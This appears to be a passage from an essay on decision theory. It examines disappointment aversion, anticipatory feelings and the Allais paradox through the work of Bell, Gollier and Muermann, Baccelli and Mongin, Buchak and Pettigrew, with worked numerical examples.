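She takes the sure $3,000 in the first pair because she can look forward to all of it without risk. In the second pair she prepares to get nothing whichever gamble she picks, so she takes the one with the higher average payoff.

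Gollier and Muermann work through Allais's two pairs of choices with a more sharply curved U. In the first pair, their decision maker expects about $857,000 from the gamble that usually pays $1 million and finds it as good as a sure $945,000, so she takes the certain $1 million. In the second pair, she expects less than $30,000 from either option, and these lower hopes make her less cautious. She prefers the 10% chance of $5 million, which she values at about $35,000, to the 11% chance of $1 million, which she values at about $33,900.

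### Why hopeful people may take less risk

Gollier and Muermann's theory satisfies dominance without a limit like the one on Bell's k. A better gamble has a higher value at any given expectation, so it also has a higher value at the best expectation.

Unlike Gul's investor, who may buy none, their investor always buys some of a risky asset that has a higher average return than a safe one. But she buys less than she would if expectations didn't matter to her. Suppose she has $10,000, her U is the logarithmic one above, and shares gain 30% or lose 20% with even odds. If expectations didn't matter to her, she would put 83% of her savings in shares. With s = 0.9, she expects to end up with $9,474 and invests 44%. With s = 1.1, she expects $10,476 and invests 40%. When she expects more, she has a smaller margin above what she expects, so she protects it more carefully. For the same reason, she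 buys more insurance.

This prediction depends on her choosing the investment with the true odds in mind and adjusting her beliefs afterwards. In a 2005 model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, optimists act on their beliefs and so take more risk. In Chen's account, naive optimists trade aggressively, but among people who recognise their own bias, pessimists may take more risk than optimists because they have less to lose relative to what they expect. Gollier and Muermann cite survey data in which more optimistic people were also more risk-averse. The correlation fits their theory but doesn't show that optimism caused the risk aversion.

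The game-show evidence is less favourable. The two investors each have $100,000, but the first had expected $150,000 and the second $60,000. With the logarithmic U and those old expectations held fixed, the first investor would value a coin toss to win or lose $20,000 the same as a sure total of $90,000, and the second the same as $97,100. The disappointed investor is more cautious, whereas contestants who had just lost large prizes took more risk. Gollier and Muermann did not design their theory for inherited expectations, but this shape of U would not extend well to them.

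### Can people choose what to believe?

The obvious objection is that people can't choose what they believe. A student who is sure that she passed an exam can't decide to think she failed. The decision maker in Gollier and Muermann's model must also keep two sets of odds in mind, the true ones to foresee her disappointment and the chosen ones to enjoy looking forward to the outcome. Gollier and Muermann acknowledge that this involves some cognitive dissonance.

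Kőszegi and Rabin require people to foresee the odds and their own choices correctly, so a person can lower her expectations only by planning to do something different. This makes the theory easier to test, because a researcher who knows the odds and the options can work out what the person should expect. Gollier and Muermann instead derive the expectation from a formula that depends on s, which is hard to measure.

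Sarver's version makes a less demanding assumption, that people can choose where to put their attention without changing their beliefs. Someone may know that her holiday has a 30% chance of being cancelled and still decide how much time to spend looking forward to it. Chen keeps the distorted beliefs but suggests that people deceive themselves unknowingly. Chen also describes an experiment by Guy Mayraz in which people predicted an asset's price from a chart. Those who would gain from a high price made higher predictions than those who would gain from a low one, and paying them more for accuracy didn't reduce the bias. Wishes can evidently influence beliefs, although people in the experiment didn't seem to weigh the cost of being wrong.

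There is better evidence that people lower their hopes at the right time. If s shrinks as the wait gets shorter, expectations should fall as the news approaches. In a 1996 study by James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez, which Chen summarises, students estimated their exam scores a month before the exam and several times between taking it and getting their results. Their forecasts were optimistic at first and became pessimistic as the results drew near. Gollier and Muermann cite other studies in which people lowered their expectations only if the news was both close and personally important. They also cite a 2004 study of recreational basketball players, in which the more overconfident players enjoyed the results of their shots less on average.

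Sitting the exam gave the students new information, so the first drop in their forecasts may have been ordinary learning. Learning is a weaker explanation for the later drops, when they had nothing more to find out. But anxiety may have brought bad results to mind, even if the students weren't trying to protect themselves from disappointment. Some may also have named a low score to avoid looking foolish while privately hoping for more. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't show that people choose their expectations.

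### The argument for counting disappointment

Even if people can't help being disappointed, they might be wrong to let it affect their choices. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), Allais was concerned from the start with how a rational person would choose, although later researchers mostly treated his example as a test of how people actually behave.

Bell thought that disappointment could be a legitimate consideration. He described someone who gives up $50 on average to avoid possible disappointment as paying for something she wants. His earlier paper on regret suggested that expected utility might become a better guide for advice, as well as a better predictor, if it took such feelings into account. The argument can be set out in four steps:

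1. Disappointment is part of what happens to a person, just as the money is.
2. The description of an outcome should include everything that matters to the person choosing.
3. Getting nothing after a 99% chance of at least $1 million is therefore a different outcome from getting nothing after a 10% chance of $5 million.
4. Independence applies only when two pairs of options differ in nothing but a shared outcome. Once the feelings are included, Allais's pairs differ in other ways too, so the usual choices don't violate it.

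Many defenders of expected utility accept the second step. *Money-Pump Arguments*, which examines whether people who depart from the theory can be exploited, defines a final outcome as a description of everything the person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. If she likes lemonade only in hot weather, a complete outcome must include the weather as well as the drink.

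Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, show how the argument works by having a ball drawn from an urn of 100. In dollars, the options are:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First gamble | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
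| 10% chance | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

Within each pair, the options pay the same on balls 12 to 100. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a person should ignore those balls, which leaves the same choice in both pairs. Someone who takes the sure million should therefore also take the 11% chance. A defender of the usual choices replies that ball 11 brings "$0 and bitter disappointment" in the first gamble but only "$0 and mild disappointment" in the last. The two pairs then differ on balls 1 to 11 as well, so the principle doesn't require matching choices.

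### When redescription goes too far

Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that if disappointment counts as part of an outcome, a payoff of zero is no longer always the same outcome. Amos Tversky warned that if outcomes could be redescribed without limit, nobody could ever violate the axioms of expected utility, and the axioms would give no guidance.

Some redescriptions are clearly reasonable, though. Baccelli and Mongin recall an example from Amartya Sen in which someone takes the middle-sized of three pieces of cake, but takes the smallest when only the two smaller pieces are on offer. Her choices look inconsistent if the outcomes are described only as pieces of cake. They make sense once the description includes whether a piece is the largest on the plate, because she is being polite and doesn't want to take that one.

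The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule to separate good redescriptions from bad ones: two outcomes count as different if and only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The colour of the ball that wins $1 million makes no difference under this rule, unless something else depends on it. Applying the rule to the Allais choices requires deciding whether it's rational to prefer getting nothing without disappointment to getting nothing with it.

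James Dreier objected that a possible reason may not be the person's actual reason. Someone may take the smallest piece of cake because she miscounted, in which case politeness doesn't make her choice consistent. The alternative rule is to distinguish two outcomes only if the person herself prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this rule is better but hard to apply. A person may say that she would be upset to lose the million without accepting that "$0 and bitter disappointment" is a separate outcome in the theorist's table.

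Their own objection is that the usual redescription is incomplete. In Bell's terms, the first gamble has an average payoff of $1.39 million, so its $1 million prize also disappoints, by $390,000, whereas a certain $1 million does not. In the second pair, winning nothing falls short of the average payoff by $110,000 with one option and $500,000 with the other. Once every disappointment is included, the options in each pair no longer share an outcome on balls 12 to 100. The sure-thing principle then doesn't apply to the example, so the choices don't violate it.

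Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory of disappointment can reproduce the Allais choices or preserve the sure-thing principle for money, but not both. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests in reply that one could keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. This seems the best answer to the charge that the rule is empty. Bell's formula averages utilities in the ordinary way, and it rules out many patterns of choice because it fixes in advance how much each shortfall hurts. But those restrictions come from the psychology in the formula, so fitting the data doesn't count in favor of the axioms.

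Redescription also adds to the impossible options that people must rank under Savage's theory, such as getting "$0 after a near-certain million" for sure, or "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. Broome and others doubt that anyone can have sensible preferences about such options. Dreier thinks the problem matters less than it seems.

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the difficulty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it requires a person to rank only the situations she considers possible. It also doesn't include the sure-thing principle as an axiom. It requires that a situation be no better than the best way it could turn out and no worse than the worst, and the Allais choices are consistent with that requirement. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson extended the theory in 2017 so that the value of getting nothing can depend on what the person could have had instead.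 The drawback of Jeffrey's approach is that it may no longer be possible to infer a single set of probabilities for a person's beliefs from her preferences.

### Caring about the whole gamble

Lara Buchak accepts the Allais choices as rational but doesn't explain them by a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares two people who would each rather have one cup of coffee than a coin toss for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first.

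Buchak adds a risk function r, which gives the weight a person puts on doing better than the worst outcome. For a chance p of x, with a smaller amount y otherwise:

Value = u(y) + r(p) × [u(x) − u(y)]

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and u is a straight line, every two-outcome gamble has the same value as in Bell's model with k = 0.5, so the person makes both common-ratio choices.

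The two explanations have different implications when nobody will feel disappointed. Suppose a dying woman can leave her daughter $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000, and the daughter will never learn the odds. If the woman is usually cautious only to avoid disappointment, she should choose the gamble, which pays $3,200 on average. In Buchak's theory, she may still choose the sure $3,000 because she cares about how badly things could go. Someone who finds that choice reasonable has reason to think disappointment isn't the whole justification for the Allais choices.

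Richard Pettigrew argues that redescription can turn Buchak's theory back into expected utility. He gives each outcome a new value that depends on the gamble it belongs to, so that the average of the new values equals Buchak's value for the gamble. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that the new values don't correspond to anything the person cares about. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and r(p) = p². Pettigrew's values are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest value. Subtracting 3 from each original utility doesn't change any of the person's choices, but the new values become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst outcome now has the lowest value.

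This reply doesn't count against Bell's redescription. When he replaces $10,000 and $0 with $11,000 and −$3,000, the better outcome stays better, and the changes represent elation (the added $1,000) and disappointment (the subtracted $3,000).

Pettigrew also argues that valuations like Buchak's are bad estimates. A person with r(p) = p² assigns a value of 25 to a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the same value to a bet that pays 100 if it lands tails. One bet will be worth 100 and the other nothing, so her squared errors add up to 6,250. Valuing each bet at 50 would reduce the total to 5,000. Buchak answers that the person's estimates are poor in this sense, but that she will never choose an option that does worse than another however the coin lands. A disappointment-averse person can answer more simply that 25 is the correct average of her satisfaction if winning gives her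 100 and losing gives her −50 because she had expected 50.

### Feelings one ought not to have

Someone who knew the odds of a fair gamble has no grounds for complaint when she loses, so one may think that her disappointment is unreasonable and that she should ignore it when she chooses. Whether decision theory supports this view depends on what it means by rationality. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin notion, on which her choices need only fit the desires she has, from a thick one, on which those desires must also be justified. On the thin notion, disappointment counts if she cares about it.

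Disappointment may still count on the thick notion. A person who is terrified of harmless spiders has a good reason to avoid a room full of them, because the terror will be unpleasant however silly it is. Likewise, a wish to avoid disappointment can be reasonable even if the disappointment isn't. But someone who could easily get over her fear would do better to do that than to keep going out of her way to avoid spiders, which suggests a similar limit for disappointment.

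The best choice can depend on whether people can lower their hopes. In Bell's example, someone can swap an even chance of $2,000 for a sure $950. If we give her weights of 0.2 for elation and 0.6 for disappointment, and she can't help expecting the average payoff, the gamble is worth $800 to her and she should swap. If she can bring herself to expect nothing, it is worth $1,200 and she should keep it.

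But if she expects nothing, she misses the pleasure of looking forward to the money. Suppose each dollar she looks forward to gives her 30 cents' worth of pleasure while she waits. The sure $950 is then worth $1,235, slightly more than the $1,200 the gamble is worth if she expects nothing. If she kept the gamble and looked forward to the full $2,000, it would be worth only $1,000. So even though she can control her hopes, she has reason to swap, because she can look forward to the sure amount without risking disappointment.
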